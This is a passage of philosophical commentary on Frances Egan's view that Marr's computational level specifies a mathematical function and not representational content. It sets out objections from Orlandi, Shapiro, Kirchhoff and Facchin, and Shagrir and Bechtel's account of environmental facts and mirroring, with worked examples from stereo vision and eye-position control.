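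Egan connects this premise with Marr's principle of modular design, which recommends splitting a large computation into parts that are as independent as the task allows. The principle gives her only limited support, because parts that operate independently can still be classified by their role in the whole. A car's starter motor, for example, works independently of its headlights, but a mechanic classifies it by what it does for the car.

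The case is also less closely tied to individualism than its history suggests. The two creatures are not duplicates, because one component is wired to eyes and the other to ears. A theorist could therefore classify the components differently because of what surrounds them inside the head, and still ignore everything outside the body. Egan points this out herself and says she is defending a narrower way of classifying states than individualism requires. An opponent of individualism who wins the argument about the visex still has to show that the world outside the body, and not only the rest of the nervous system, affects how states should be classified.

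Egan prefers the narrower classification mainly for its generality. Other things being equal, she argues, the fewer facts about context a theorist uses to classify states, the more cases the resulting generalisations cover. If explorers found creatures on a distant planet who behaved just as people do, scientists would naturally look for underlying states that the two populations share, despite their different histories and surroundings. Keeping the device separate from its setting also lets a theorist ask how it would behave in a different setting. Egan compares this with how physicists since Galileo have treated a leaf's fall in a storm as the result of several separate factors.

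This is a good reason for having narrow types, but content lets theorists generalize in another way. The description "recovers depth from the images in the two eyes" would apply to an animal whose visual system used a quite different function from ours, while a mathematical description would put that animal and us in different classes. Which classification is more general depends on which similarities one wants to capture.

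In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of Egan's 2025 book, Orlandi (2026) objects more directly that Egan begs the question by assuming that the same kind of state could have a different content in another system. The auditory system may compute the same function as the visual filter, but Orlandi thinks that whether its states are of the same kind depends on what they represent and what they are designed to represent. Similarly, an aneroid barometer, which contains a sealed metal capsule that air pressure squeezes, can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge.

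The charge is fair against the bare claim that the two filters are the same kind of device. Anyone who types states by content will deny that claim, however physically alike the devices are. But Egan also appeals to generality, and this gives a reason for using narrow types that does not assume them from the start, even if it is not decisive.

The barometer example fits Egan's view about as well as it fits Orlandi's. A shop has good reason to stock altimeters and barometers separately, but an engineer would explain how the capsule moves the needle in the same way for both, and would mention height only to explain why one dial is marked in metres. Both ways of classifying the instrument are legitimate, as they were for Egan's answering machines, so the example doesn't settle which one a theorist uses at Marr's top level.

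### Marr's text and Chomsky's reading

Egan thinks Marr himself used the computational level to specify a mathematical function. Her strongest evidence is his remark that the formula for the filter specifies precisely what the retina does. In *Vision*, the formula appears above a drawing of a slice of retina. Marr then calls the formula an adequate description, while admitting that he takes "an unashamedly information-processing point of view".

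Egan finds more evidence in Marr's account of the primal sketch. The processes that assemble its edges, bars and blobs into larger groups use only their position, length, width and orientation. To join two short segments that lie end to end, a process needs no information about whether they come from the rim of a table or a crack in the plaster.

Marr also warned that a single zero-crossing may not be "physically meaningful", and a small change to the earlier example shows why. Suppose one point in an evenly lit row reads 13 when it should read 10. The intensities 10, 10, 13, 10, 10, 10 give outputs of 3, −6, 3 and 0. The sign changes twice, although the scene has no boundary there.

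Egan's description of the elements of the primal sketch has changed over time. In 1991 she called them abstract properties of the image, and in 1992 she said that the theory treats them as uninterpreted structures. By 1999 she accepted that Marr describes edges as representing changes in depth, surface orientation, illumination or reflectance in the scene. On her 1999 account, Marr describes features of the image only when he can find no useful description in terms of the scene.

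The 1999 version of Egan's argument is the closest to Marr's text. In it, she concedes much to Burge by portraying Marr as ascribing wide contents wherever he could. She can allow this because she holds that the ascriptions are not part of the theory. But Marr did not label his sentences as theory or exposition, so quoting him cannot settle which sentences belong to the theory.

The filter is a favourable example for Egan, too, because it belongs to the earliest stage of vision. She has at least one nearly as clear example from a later stage, Shimon Ullman's theory of how people see the solid shape of a moving object. As Egan describes it, the function takes three views of four points that don't all lie in one plane, and gives the one rigid arrangement consistent with them. Each view supplies two coordinates for each point, so the input is twenty-four numbers. The output is a set of three-dimensional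 coordinates. "Rigid" here means only that the distances between the points stay the same. Most objects are rigid, but that is a further fact about the world.

Noam Chomsky reads Marr much as Egan does, but goes further. In "Language and Nature" (1995), he wrote that Marr's theory contains no notion like "content" or "representation of". He thought Burge and others had confused the theory with an informal presentation meant to motivate it. On this reading, when Marr calls something a representation, he is naming a kind of internal structure without relating it to anything outside. Similarly, one can call a picture a unicorn-picture without supposing that there is a unicorn it depicts.

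Chomsky held a similar view of language. In 1992 he suggested that another organism might have the brain state that constitutes a person's knowledge of language, but connected to systems that use it for moving about. Egan cites this as a parallel to the visex and the audex.

In 2014, Egan nevertheless made three criticisms of Chomsky's reading of Marr. First, if a representation is just a state that comes between input and output in an intelligent system, then far too many states are representations. Second, Chomsky overlooks that describing a device as computing a function means treating its inputs and outputs as standing for numbers or other mathematical objects. Third, he dismisses the informal presentation as a reflection of parochial human interests, whereas Egan thinks theorists need it to show that they have explained the ability they set out to explain. People describe that ability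 as seeing what is where, a description that already involves success and error.

Chomsky's claim that there is no meaningful question about the content of a frog's visual states is also hard to find in Marr's work. Marr raised this question when he wrote that frogs, strictly speaking, detect small moving spots and not flies. To keep his reading, Chomsky would have to treat the remark as part of Marr's informal presentation. That is possible, but his evidence would then come from a view about what science should include and not from what Marr wrote.

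### Shapiro's objection

In *A Clearer Vision*, Lawrence Shapiro (1997) argues that Egan focuses on the wrong level and equates the goals of computational psychology with those of its algorithmic level. In his view, the computational level is essential to explaining vision, and theorists' explanations at that level are intentional and depend on the environment.

The objection applies fairly well to Egan's 1992 argument. In it, Egan classifies states as symbols on which a system performs formal operations, and Marr placed symbols and operations at his middle level. Egan also wrote that computational theorists aim to characterise the mechanisms underlying cognitive abilities. Marr had criticised Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on production systems, which are programs built from condition-and-action rules, because he thought they were studying a mechanism rather than a problem.

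Egan anticipated this difficulty. She suggested that Marr's advice to study the problem first is a way to reach the right account of the mechanism, and that a complete account of a mechanism covers all three of his levels. She argued that the word "mechanism" does not restrict a theorist to neurons or algorithms.

Egan replied to Shapiro directly in 1999. She accepts that Marr characterises parts of the visual system by their tasks, but points out that he specifies the filter's task with a formula. This is a good reply to the charge of confusing levels. Many different algorithms can compute the Laplacian of a Gaussian, so a theorist who names that function has not yet described anything at Marr's middle level, the level of algorithms.

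Shapiro can still point out that Marr wanted the top level both to name the function and to explain why a visual system computes this function and not some other. That explanation has to refer to light and surfaces. In 1992 Egan treated assumptions about the normal environment as a supplement to a computational theory, but by 2014 she counted general facts about that environment as part of the theory proper.

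With the change, explanations at the top level do refer to the environment, as Shapiro argues, but that does not make them intentional. Sharp changes of intensity usually come from the boundaries of objects or from changes in lighting, and a theorist can cite this fact about the world without saying that any state represents a boundary.

Shapiro and another critic, Keith Butler, thought that Egan's view had an absurd consequence. If she is right, the states that a computational theory of vision describes are not essentially visual, since the same states could occur in a system for hearing. Egan accepts the consequence but denies that it is absurd. She thinks that for a state to be visual is just for it to have visual content under the interpretation appropriate to the actual environment. She adds that it would be odd to demand that scientists explain representation using states that are themselves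 essentially representational, because they would then never explain it in more basic terms.

A reader of Egan's précis of her 2025 book raised the same issue again, objecting that theorists begin from an ability already described in terms of representation. Egan agreed, but replied that it does not follow that their explanation is in those terms. Her reply is logically correct. Chemists, for example, explain why water is wet without supposing that single molecules are wet. Shapiro can still argue that the best explanation of vision is an intentional one, but he would need to show what such an explanation adds to the function and the facts about the environment.

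### From explanatory models to an intentional gloss

Throughout these exchanges, Egan has held that what visual states represent is not part of the theory, but she has changed her account of what such content is. Her 1991 and 1992 papers compare it to models in physics. James Clerk Maxwell, for example, represented Michael Faraday's lines of force as liquid flowing through tubes. The laws of the liquid correspond to the laws of the field, so a physicist can reason about the familiar liquid and apply the results to the field without supposing that the field contains tubes. Egan proposed that an interpretation of the visual system similarly makes difficult mathematics easier to follow by matching the system's states to features of the scene.

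The comparison is limited because physicists did not set out to explain anything about liquid in tubes, whereas theorists of vision do set out to explain how people see surfaces. Egan had already noted in 1991 that describing states by what they represent helps a theorist show that the theory answers the questions it began with. In 1999 she called this the most important use of content and said it was unique to psychology. The device would compute the same function in any environment, but in some environments computing it would not enable a creature to see.

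According to *Function-Theoretic Explanation*, Egan's *Computation and content* (1995) developed the view that Marr's computational level contains a mathematical function and general facts about the environment.

In *Computational models* (2010), Egan describes representational content as a gloss on the computational characterisation of a process. This is not a sharp break with the earlier view, since she says in *Reply to Matthen* that one might think of an explanatory gloss as a "commonsense model". But a gloss is looser than Maxwell's tubes. By 2025 she described it simply as an informal characterisation, and she holds that a theorist chooses one partly for its usefulness.

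Her treatment of numbers changed more. In 1992 she used the pairing of an adding device's symbols with numbers as an example of interpretation, and she held that the contents an interpretation assigns are not part of the theory. In a footnote to the 1999 paper, she conceded that specifying the mathematical function a device computes is already a semantic characterisation of a sort. In 2014 she explicitly distinguished mathematical content, which is part of the theory and which computational states have essentially, from cognitive content, which is part of the gloss.

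This division matters more in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), where Egan is a realist about computational structures but not about what they represent. Shagrir points out that if cognitive content were only a gloss but helped to identify a computation, the computation would be partly a gloss too. Egan could then no longer call computational structures "as real as written texts, maps and so on".

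Egan's later view also means that a realization function, which groups physical states into symbols, is no longer enough to determine what a system computes, as it was in her 1992 account. A circuit whose voltages are grouped into symbols is an adder only once someone assigns numbers to those symbols. Her theory therefore includes an interpretation in terms of numbers but excludes one in terms of edges and surfaces, and she needs to explain why she treats them so differently.

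## Whether states that stand for numbers represent anything

Egan treats numbers differently from edges because she thinks that if a device computes a function, its states must represent numbers. Its input states represent the function's arguments, and its output states represent the function's values. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, she calls this "a trivial consequence" of saying that the device computes the function. Her critics doubt that anything so trivial can count as representation.

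### Assigning numbers to a calculator

In an example from Egan's 2025 book, a pocket calculator matches the sum 53 + 47 = 100 if the states that the realization and interpretation functions map to 53 and 47 together cause the state mapped to 100.

One match proves little, because a broken calculator that always ended up in the state for 100 would pass the test with 53 and 47 but fail it with 10 and 20. The match has to hold for a wide range of inputs under the same assignment of numbers to states, and whether it does depends on how the machine works.

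Egan has become more cautious about what assigning numbers to states shows. In slides for a talk, she wrote that a computational theory takes states to "literally represent" numbers, and recommended being "straightforwardly realist" about these contents (Egan 2018). In the 2026 précis of her book, she sees "little point in asking" whether the brain's structures really represent specific vectors. She says that describing them this way has a pragmatic rationale, as she thinks all attributions of content do.

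### The comparison with measurement

Egan's book compares computational descriptions with measurement. When an object is at 20°C, the number 20 marks where its temperature falls among other temperatures and is not something in the object. According to Orlandi, Egan holds that the physical magnitudes and the numbers share a structure of relations, which makes the mapping between them more than a fiction. A mass of seven grams needs no further relation to the number seven.

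The comparison with measurement supports Egan's claim that a mathematical description can be true of a physical thing without the thing having numbers in it. It is less helpful for the claim that physical states represent numbers, because in measurement numbers represent physical states, as when the number twenty represents a temperature, and not the reverse.

Pouring water shows the same difficulty. If someone empties a two-litre jug and a three-litre jug into a tank, the tank holds five litres. The volumes match a correct sum, as would any other amounts that fit in the tank, but the water in the first jug doesn't seem to represent the number two.

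Egan extends the comparison with temperature scales to beliefs, but Orlandi points out that choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit seems more arbitrary than choosing which belief to ascribe to someone. Computation differs from temperature in a similar way. Converting a temperature to Fahrenheit leaves the temperature as it was, but relabelling a device's states by the same rule can change which function the device is said to compute. Suppose an adder's states for 10 and 20 cause its state for 30. The conversion turns these numbers into 50, 68 and 86. Since 50 + 68 is 118, the device no longer adds under the new labels, but computes x + y − 32.

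Orlandi doubts that a bare mapping should be called "content". The mapping describes the system's causal organization and predicts its behaviour, but saying that the system also represents numbers explains little more. She adds that a realist would ask why the mapping works, and would answer that the system's states really have content. This point is weaker, since the mapping from volumes to numbers also works for the jugs.

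### Does the mathematics belong only to the model?

Michael Kirchhoff argues in *The Idealized Mind* (2025) that Egan mistakes the mathematics, a feature of the scientist's model, for a feature of the brain. His *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* uses Marr's edge filter as an example. The formula treats light as varying continuously and without noise, applies over an infinite domain and allows unlimited precision. Neurons can't do any of this. Kirchhoff compares the formula with the ideal gas law, which ignores the forces between molecules. Physicists use the law without believing that real gases lack these forces, and he thinks neuroscientists should likewise not attribute the filter to the brain.

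Mohan Matthen had made a similar complaint, that neural networks are too "jittery" for anyone to say exactly which function they compute. In *Explaining representation*, Egan (2013) replied that hand calculators are noisy too, and that any physical system computes a function only under idealization. She answers Kirchhoff in much the same way, saying that a description can be approximately true of a brain, and that if noise prevented brains from computing, it would also prevent laptops from computing. In *Comments on The Idealized Mind*, Maley also objects that Kirchhoff's reasoning would apply to every physical system. Kirchhoff denies that his view of brains depends on what laptops do, but in *Author’s Reply to Corey Maley* he says that a computer cannot literally compute the filter "in the mathematical sense".

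The gas law helps Egan more than Kirchhoff does. A physicist who applies it to a thin gas claims that halving the volume at a constant temperature will roughly double the pressure, which is literally true. Egan can likewise claim that the retina's outputs are roughly those the formula gives, without claiming that neurons have infinite precision.

Kirchhoff's better objection in the same exchange is that a system may be interpretable as adding without actually adding. Egan asks what more there could be to adding than having a causal organization that fits the interpretation. "We can't somehow force the mathematics into the world", she writes. This is a good defence of the claim that calculators and brains compute, but it explains computing entirely by causes and a mapping. That gives no reason to think the states represent numbers, since a gas's pressure also follows a mathematical law without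 representing anything.

### What ties a state to its number

In *Troubles with mathematical contents* (2024), Facchin argues that mathematical content fails tests that Egan applies to other theories of content. These tests require a theory to give each state a definite content, allow for error, and be naturalistic, explaining content in terms that don't already involve meaning. Egan excuses cognitive content from the last requirement because it belongs only to the gloss. She cannot excuse mathematical content in the same way, because she makes it part of the theory.

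In 2014, Egan thought it unlikely that anyone could naturalize mathematical content, but she denied that computational science needed anyone to do so. Facchin objects that the theory would then contain unexplained meaning. He considers the alternative that a state represents a number simply because some interpretation function pairs the two. This account is naturalistic, since a pairing can exist whether or not anyone uses it, but it allows far too many pairings. A device that adds numbers from 1 to 9 can also be interpreted as computing a function on US presidents, numbered in order of office. Given Jackson, the seventh, and Harrison, the ninth, it produces Lincoln, the sixteenth.

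According to Shagrir, Egan replies in her book that such deviant interpretations explain nothing, whereas mathematical content characterizes the causal organization behind a capacity. This answers the presidents example, since nobody could use the presidents' names to predict the device's behaviour without first converting them back into numbers. Shagrir thinks it does not answer cases in which two rival mappings of one device are both explanatory.

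Facchin's most troublesome example is a logic gate with two states, @ and #. When its input is @ its output is #, and when its input is # its output is @. If one state stands for true and the other for false, the gate computes negation, which turns true into false and false into true. This holds whichever state stands for true, so the function the gate computes does not determine which truth value each state represents.

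Egan could answer that the choice between the two assignments doesn't matter, since both describe the gate's causal organization equally well. This seems right, but it means there is no fact about whether @ represents true. She could still say that computing negation is essential to the gate, but she would have to give up her 2014 claim that each state has its particular mathematical content essentially.

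Facchin also accuses Egan of arguing in a circle. She seems to hold that a system computes because it represents numbers, and also that it represents numbers because it computes. He considers explaining computation first, but finds no account of computation that would help:

- Semantic accounts define computation by representation, so they bring the circle back.
- Mapping accounts require only a suitable mapping, so they let everything compute. Someone could group all the states of a rock into a single state x, and the rock would compute the function that takes x to x. It would then represent something too.
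- Mechanistic accounts count only mechanisms whose function is to compute. They exclude the rock, but still don't settle what @ stands for.

Egan can avoid the circularity. She wrote in 2014 that to describe a mechanism as computing a function "just is" to construe its inputs and outputs as representing numbers. If these are two descriptions of one fact, neither has to explain the other. She also said in 2020 that she was offering only an account of what representations do in explanations of cognitive capacities, not a general theory of representation. The mapping for the rock explains no such capacity. Both replies work, but they imply that representing numbers adds nothing to computing the function.

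Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, thinks Egan gave up on naturalizing mathematical content too soon. His example is a cell in the retina that fires faster when the centre of its patch is bright and the surrounding ring is dark, and slower in the opposite case. For a boundary passing over the patch with light on its right and darkness on its left, Matthen defines a function R that equals 1 when the boundary is just to the left of the centre, −1 when it is just to the right, and 0 otherwise. Experimenters can check that the cell's firing follows R, and physiologists can explain how. Matthen sees no reason biologists could not add that natural selection favoured such cells because they compute R.

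This is a naturalistic account of how the firing depends on the light. It does not connect the firing to the numbers 1, 0 and −1. An experimenter could label the firing 5, 3 and 2 instead, or "fast", "normal" and "slow", and the results would be the same. Matthen leaves aside the question of what it means for a cell to compute a function, although any relation to numbers would have to come from the answer.

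### Mistakes that the numbers may not explain

Facchin's other main argument is that mathematical contents sometimes fail to explain what Egan wants them to explain. He begins with a case in which they seem to succeed: someone reaching for a cup overshoots because the motor system has miscalculated the vector from hand to cup. The overshoot increases with the length of the vector. Facchin thinks mathematical contents can explain successes and failures only where there is some such correlation.

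Facchin finds none in adversarial examples. These are inputs, such as images, with changes too slight for people to see that make a neural network misclassify them with great confidence. An image that fools one network often fools others in the same way, even if their structures and learned parameters differ. He argues that the networks therefore make the same mistake with different mathematical contents, and adds that researchers explain the mistake by cognitive content. Zhou and Firestone, for example, found that people could guess at well above chance which label a machine would give such an image. They suggested that networks fail to distinguish looking like a tiger, as a plush toy does, from looking to be a tiger.

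The argument counts a network's parameters among its mathematical contents. But Egan assigns these contents primarily to inputs and outputs, and two networks with different parameters can give the same image the same wrong label, so that their input and output contents match. Facchin makes a stronger point when he says that this match explains little, because it only restates the mistake. Egan's explanations rely on functions that mathematicians already understand, such as addition, and nobody had that kind of understanding of the functions these networks had learned.

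Facchin's reaching example supports Egan less than it appears to. He credits a reviewer with the point that miscalculating the square root of 75 would not explain why someone failed to grasp a cup, unless the 75 was, say, an estimate of depth. Egan can reply that the state normally varies with the cup's distance, and this fact about the environment completes the explanation. But then the explanation depends on how the state relates to the cup, and it is unclear why the state must also represent a number.

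### Wrong sums

In 2020 Egan wrote that a state with content has a satisfaction condition, a condition under which it represents accurately. In a footnote to her 2014 paper, she suggests that mathematical content meets this requirement, because a malfunctioning device may misrepresent the output of its function.

Suppose a calculator receives 2 and 3 and goes into its state for 6. The same state would be correct after 2 and 4, so the number alone does not make it a mistake. The calculator has made a mistake only if its state represents the sum of 2 and 3 as six, but the mapping from states to numbers assigns the state only a number. Something must also determine that the calculator was supposed to add, since 6 would be the correct output for some other function of 2 and 3.

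The designer's intentions settle what a calculator was supposed to do. For a brain, Egan could appeal instead to the capacity that the theorist wants to explain. But she already uses that capacity to set the standard of success for cognitive content, which she places in the representational gloss. In 2017 she wrote that mathematical descriptions support talk of correctness and mistakes, but in her 2018 slides she confined these notions to the gloss.

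Egan therefore has to choose how to interpret the mapping. She can treat it as a way of locating physical states on a scale. Brains would still literally compute functions, and no relation between neurons and numbers would need explaining. But the states would not be right or wrong about numbers, so by her own definition they would have no content. Her complaint that Chomsky leaves out the numbers that a computing device's states stand for would also be much weaker.

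Or she can hold that the states really represent numbers and can misrepresent them. She would then need to explain why a state represents one number rather than another, and why the device should be judged correct or mistaken by one function rather than another. She thinks nobody can answer the same kinds of questions about representing edges without appealing to a theorist's interests.

Her recent writing is closer to the first option, which would do little to weaken her account of how brains work. But if she takes it, Marr's top level, as she reads it, contains a mathematical function and no content of any kind. Numbers would still belong in the theory and edges in the gloss, but only because a theorist needs numbers to state the function.

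## What the "why" adds: facts about the environment

A mathematical function does not by itself explain why computing it helps an animal see, whether or not the states that compute it represent numbers. Marr expected the computational level to explain this too. Kroustallis (2006), in *Content individuation in Marr's theory of vision*, accordingly divides that level into a "what" that concerns information processing and a "why" that introduces constraints. Shagrir (2010), in *Marr on Computational-Level Theories*, argues that the "why" has its own explanatory role, to show that the function suits a given visual task. He and Bechtel later developed this into a reading in which the "what" is a mathematical function and the "why" is a set of facts about the system's physical environment.

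### More than the name of a task

Many philosophers read the top level more simply, in a way Shagrir and Bechtel call the standard interpretation. On this reading, the level specifies the task, such as turning a pattern of light intensities into a representation of edges, and the real explanation begins at the middle level, with the algorithm. Daniel Dennett, who reads Marr in roughly this way, complained that "computational" was a misleading name for the top level.

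Shagrir and Bechtel agree that vision scientists try to explain tasks described in terms of representation, but object that scientists can often describe the task before they have any computational theory. Physiologists had found cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines at particular angles long before Marr wrote about edges. If naming the task were enough, those physiologists would already have been working at Marr's top level, and Marr would have had little reason to complain that brain scientists neglected it. The name "computational level" is misleading, as Dennett complains, only if the level does no more than he thinks it does.

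This objection doesn't apply to Burge, who never held that the computational level only names a task. He thought it shows how the visual system solves the problem of representing things correctly, which already requires some kind of "why".

Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver proposed a different reading in 2011. They regard Marr's top two levels as sketches of a mechanism, which neuroscientists complete by identifying the mechanism's parts. Shagrir and Bechtel reply that this merges two levels that Marr kept separate. An algorithm describes steps inside the head, while the top level relates the function to the environment.

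### Matching the images from the two eyes

Shagrir and Bechtel's main example is stereo vision. The brain can estimate depth from disparity, but first it has to match marks in the left eye's image with marks in the right eye's image that come from the same thing. Suppose each eye receives a row of four identical marks, L1 to L4 in the left eye and R1 to R4 in the right. Any left mark could go with any right mark, so there are 16 possible pairs. The table gives the disparity of each pair, measured here as the left mark's place in its row minus the right mark's place.

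| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L1** | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| **L2** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| **L3** | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **L4** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

People who look at such a display see four marks side by side at about the same distance. They have matched L1 with R1, L2 with R2 and so on, along the diagonal of zeros. The other 12 pairs are what Marr calls false targets. He points out that another solution seems just as good in principle, with L1 matched to R4, L2 to R3, L3 to R2 and L4 to R1. The marks would then appear one behind another, but nobody sees them that way.

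Marr and Poggio proposed that the visual system follows two main rules. The first, uniqueness, allows each mark at most one partner, with rare exceptions. If every mark must also have a partner, this leaves 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways of matching the two rows. The second rule, continuity, requires disparity to vary smoothly almost everywhere. The receding line has disparities of −3, −1, 1 and 3. The row of marks seen side by side has a disparity of 0 throughout, and it is the only one of the 24 in which the disparity never changes. (A third rule, compatibility, forbids matching marks of different kinds, which makes no difference here.)

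A function that pairs marks by these rules belongs to the "what". "Almost everywhere" is less precise than the formula for the edge filter, but the rules are still about positions and differences between positions. A programmer could apply them to two lists of numbers without knowing that the numbers came from eyes.

Marr wrote that the two images alone give no reason why L1 should not match R3. He justified these rules by facts about physical objects. A point on a surface can be in only one place at a time, which supports uniqueness. Matter holds together in objects whose surfaces are mostly smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. Distance therefore changes abruptly only at object boundaries, which take up little of the image, and this supports continuity.

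Marr also argued that the rules are enough to pick out the correct matches. He considered a white surface covered with random black dots. Suppose that dots occupy 100 of 1,000 positions in each image. If one image is shifted over the other by the correct disparity, all 100 dots coincide. If the shift is wrong, a dot meets another dot only by chance, about one time in ten, so only about 10 coincide. As long as the disparity stays nearly constant over a large enough area, the correct matching stands out.

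For Marr, giving the computational theory of a process means finding an assumption of this kind about the environment and showing that it holds. Naming the task or stating the function is not enough. This strongly supports Shagrir and Bechtel's reading.

To show what the facts about surfaces contribute, Shagrir and Bechtel imagine a world in which surfaces are so spiky that disparity changes sharply almost everywhere. Perhaps no matching would satisfy continuity there, and if one did, we would have no reason to expect it to be correct. The four marks might be the tips of four spikes, one behind another, straight in front of the viewer's nose. Each eye would receive the same row of marks as before. The visual system would compute the same function perfectly and match L1 with R1, as it does in our world, but the match would be wrong because the two marks would come from different spikes.

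Describing the machinery would not reveal the difference either. In Marr and Poggio's first algorithm, units that stand for competing matches inhibit one another, and units that stand for neighbouring matches with the same disparity excite one another. This network would settle into the same state in both worlds if given the same two images. It succeeds in ours because our world contains few surfaces like the spiky ones.

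The "why" does not have to show that a function is the best one possible. Shagrir and Bechtel allow for rules of thumb that work because they capture real relations in the world, and that fail in conditions a theorist can specify. Uniqueness is one such rule, and it can fail when two marks lie on a single line of sight from one eye while the other eye sees them separately.

Shagrir and Bechtel think that Marr relied too much on common knowledge to find the relevant facts. Poggio wrote in 1981 that a theorist needs only general knowledge about the world, such as that most objects are solid. Shagrir and Bechtel prefer the example of the psychologist James Gibson, who studied perception by studying what the surroundings offer an animal. Marr credited Gibson with coming nearest to a computational theory of perception. Gibson's successors had to run experiments to find the facts they needed. Warren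 and Whang, for instance, varied the width of doorways and showed in 1987 that the light reaching a walker carries information about whether she can go straight through or has to turn sideways.

### Keeping track of where the eyes point

The neural integrator, the brainstem network that controls eye position, has a simpler function than stereo matching, and one that researchers can write down exactly. When the head turns, canals in the inner ear signal its velocity, and the eyes turn the opposite way at the same speed, which keeps the scene still on the retina. The motor neurons need a velocity signal to move the eyes and a position signal to hold them in place. The integrator produces the position signal from the velocity signal.

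An eye's position E at time t is its starting position plus its accumulated velocity v:

E(t) = E(0) + ∫₀ᵗ v(s) ds.

Suppose an eye starts 4 degrees to the right of centre and moves further right. Multiplying its average velocity in each tenth of a second by 0.1 seconds gives the distance it covers in that time, and adding these distances to the initial 4 degrees gives its position.

| Tenth of a second | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
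|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity (degrees per second) | 10 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance covered (degrees) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Position at the end (degrees) | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the network's output also rises above its resting rate by four impulses a second for each degree, it should go from 16 to 20, then 32, then 40, and stay at 40.

The last two columns show that a network that integrates also has a memory, because the total stays the same when the velocity falls to zero. Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022) describes evidence that people use such a memory. They can hold their eyes still for dozens of seconds in complete darkness, and when the memory is damaged, their eyes drift steadily back towards a resting point. A network that multiplied successive velocities could not provide this memory, because its result would be zero whenever the eye stopped,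 wherever it was pointing.

According to Bechtel and Shagrir, the fact that makes integration suit the task also helped researchers discover which function the network computes. Recordings had shown that the network turns signals coding eye velocity into signals coding eye position. Researchers already knew that position is the integral of velocity, so they inferred that the network integrates.

### The proposal that the brain mirrors a relation in the world

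In the eye-movement example, integration relates the network's output to its input, and it also relates the eye's position to its velocity. Shagrir thinks the "why" generally explains in this way, by showing that the relation between a system's inputs and outputs has the same mathematical form as some relation in the world. He calls this mirroring, and his 2022 book gives a definition. Let g be the function that takes a physical input x to a physical output y, and let I be a mapping that pairs these inputs and outputs with things in the world. Then g mirrors a relation R if

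g(x) = y exactly when I(x) stands in the relation R to I(y).

In the example, x is the network's input over half a second, and y is its output at the end of that time. Given the starting position, the mapping I pairs x with a course of eye velocities and y with an eye position, and R holds between a course of velocities and the position it leads to.

The likeness is only in form. Shagrir illustrates this with a family tree in which a double arrow joins the names of two married people. Being joined by a double arrow has little in common with being married, except that both relations are symmetrical. If the arrow joins John's name to Mary's, it also joins Mary's to John's, and if John is married to Mary, Mary is married to John.

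Mirroring fits the integrator perfectly, but stereo matching is less straightforward. If the pairing function mirrors anything, it mirrors the relation between two marks that come from the same point on a surface. It does not mirror the smoothness of surfaces, but that smoothness explains why it mirrors this relation reliably. The facts that justify a function can therefore differ from the relation it mirrors, although in the integrator they are the same.

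Bechtel and Shagrir acknowledge that Marr never explicitly discusses isomorphism or structural similarity, and that any such match in the brain would be approximate. Their evidence for the idea is that it makes sense of his theories of edges and stereo vision. A reader could accept their division between "what" and "why", which the text strongly supports, and remain undecided about mirroring.

### Environmental facts and contents

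Shagrir and Bechtel insist that the facts in the "why" are not contents of representations. Most surfaces would be smooth even if no animal had eyes, and stereo matching can work without any brain state representing them as smooth. Similarly, a key turns because its cuts match the lengths of the pins in the lock, and it does not have to represent the pins to do so.

In stereo vision, a theorist can state even the standard of success without mentioning content. L1 and R1 are a correct match if light from the same point on a surface produced both, and a physicist could check this by tracing the light. The theorist can then explain why the function gives correct matches without saying that any state represents a surface.

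Egan includes such facts in what she calls the ecological component of a computational theory. In her précis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, she describes this component as general facts about an organism's normal environment, including reliable correlations between things in it and the organism's internal structures. She holds that these facts explain why computing the function is enough for the organism to succeed in that environment. On this account, calling one of those structures a representation of an edge adds a gloss.

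This brings her close to Shagrir and Bechtel. They accuse her of downplaying the "why". That complaint is fair to make about her early papers, where facts about the environment only supplemented the theory, but it is harder to sustain against a theory with an ecological component. They also concede the point she cares about most. They say that what cells in the retina and the primary visual cortex carry information about has no explanatory role at the computational level and is "perhaps, only a gloss".

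Egan's correlations differ from facts about surfaces in one respect, because they connect particular brain states with particular things outside the brain. In the numerical example, an output of 40 normally goes with an eye at 10 degrees. If a weak muscle leaves the eye at 8 degrees while the output is 40, the correlation fails on that occasion, much as smoke sometimes occurs without fire. To say that the output represents the eye as being at 10 degrees goes further, because it implies that the output is mistaken.

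A reader of the précis doubted that theorists could pick out the relevant correlations without first interpreting the states. Egan answered that theorists start with the ability they want to explain and look for features of the environment that correlate with its successful exercise. They can then test hypotheses about which features a state tracks without assuming what the state means. The stereo example supports her answer, at least where a physicist could check success by tracing light.

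Burge's example of the white paper is harder for her. The ecological component can include the paper's reflectance, and the fact that the visual system's output varies with reflectance and hardly at all with lighting. But scientists want to explain the ability to see the paper's colour correctly, and here they have no separate test of success like the one for matching marks.

J. Brendan Ritchie discusses the place of content in Marr's work in "The Content of Marr's Information-Processing Framework" (2019). In the earlier *Representational Content and the Science of Vision* (2015), he describes the difficulty as a tension between two themes in vision science's explanations. The first is that the states underlying object perception represent things in the world. The second is that vision transforms information latent in the retinal image into a form that other systems can use. Ritchie argues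 that the second theme presupposes that a state gets its content from the information it reliably carries, and that carrying information is not sufficient for having a particular content. For example, a state that carries information about a surface also carries information about the image the surface casts on the retina.

Ritchie therefore agrees with Egan that reliable correlations are not enough for content. He draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks vision science cannot explain how people see objects without mental representations. In his view, the field needs a better account of what gives states their content, and he expects philosophical theories of content to help. If he is right, the ecological component lists facts that any such account would have to use, but it does not complete the explanation of object vision.

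### Can mirroring do without contents?

Shagrir's definition of mirroring relies on the mapping I, which pairs brain states with things in the world. Morton used the same sort of mapping and understood it as an interpretation that assigns contents. This raises the question of whether a theorist can specify the mapping without saying what the states stand for.

The question matters because mirroring is very easy to find if any mapping is allowed. A network that integrates mirrors the relation between an eye's velocity and its position, but it also mirrors the relation between a train's speed and the distance it has travelled, or between the rate at which water runs into a bath and the amount in it. Shagrir mentions this familiar point as a reason to deny that a structural match is sufficient for representation. It also means that the "why" has to specify eyes, because the network's mirroring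 something does not explain why it is good at controlling them.

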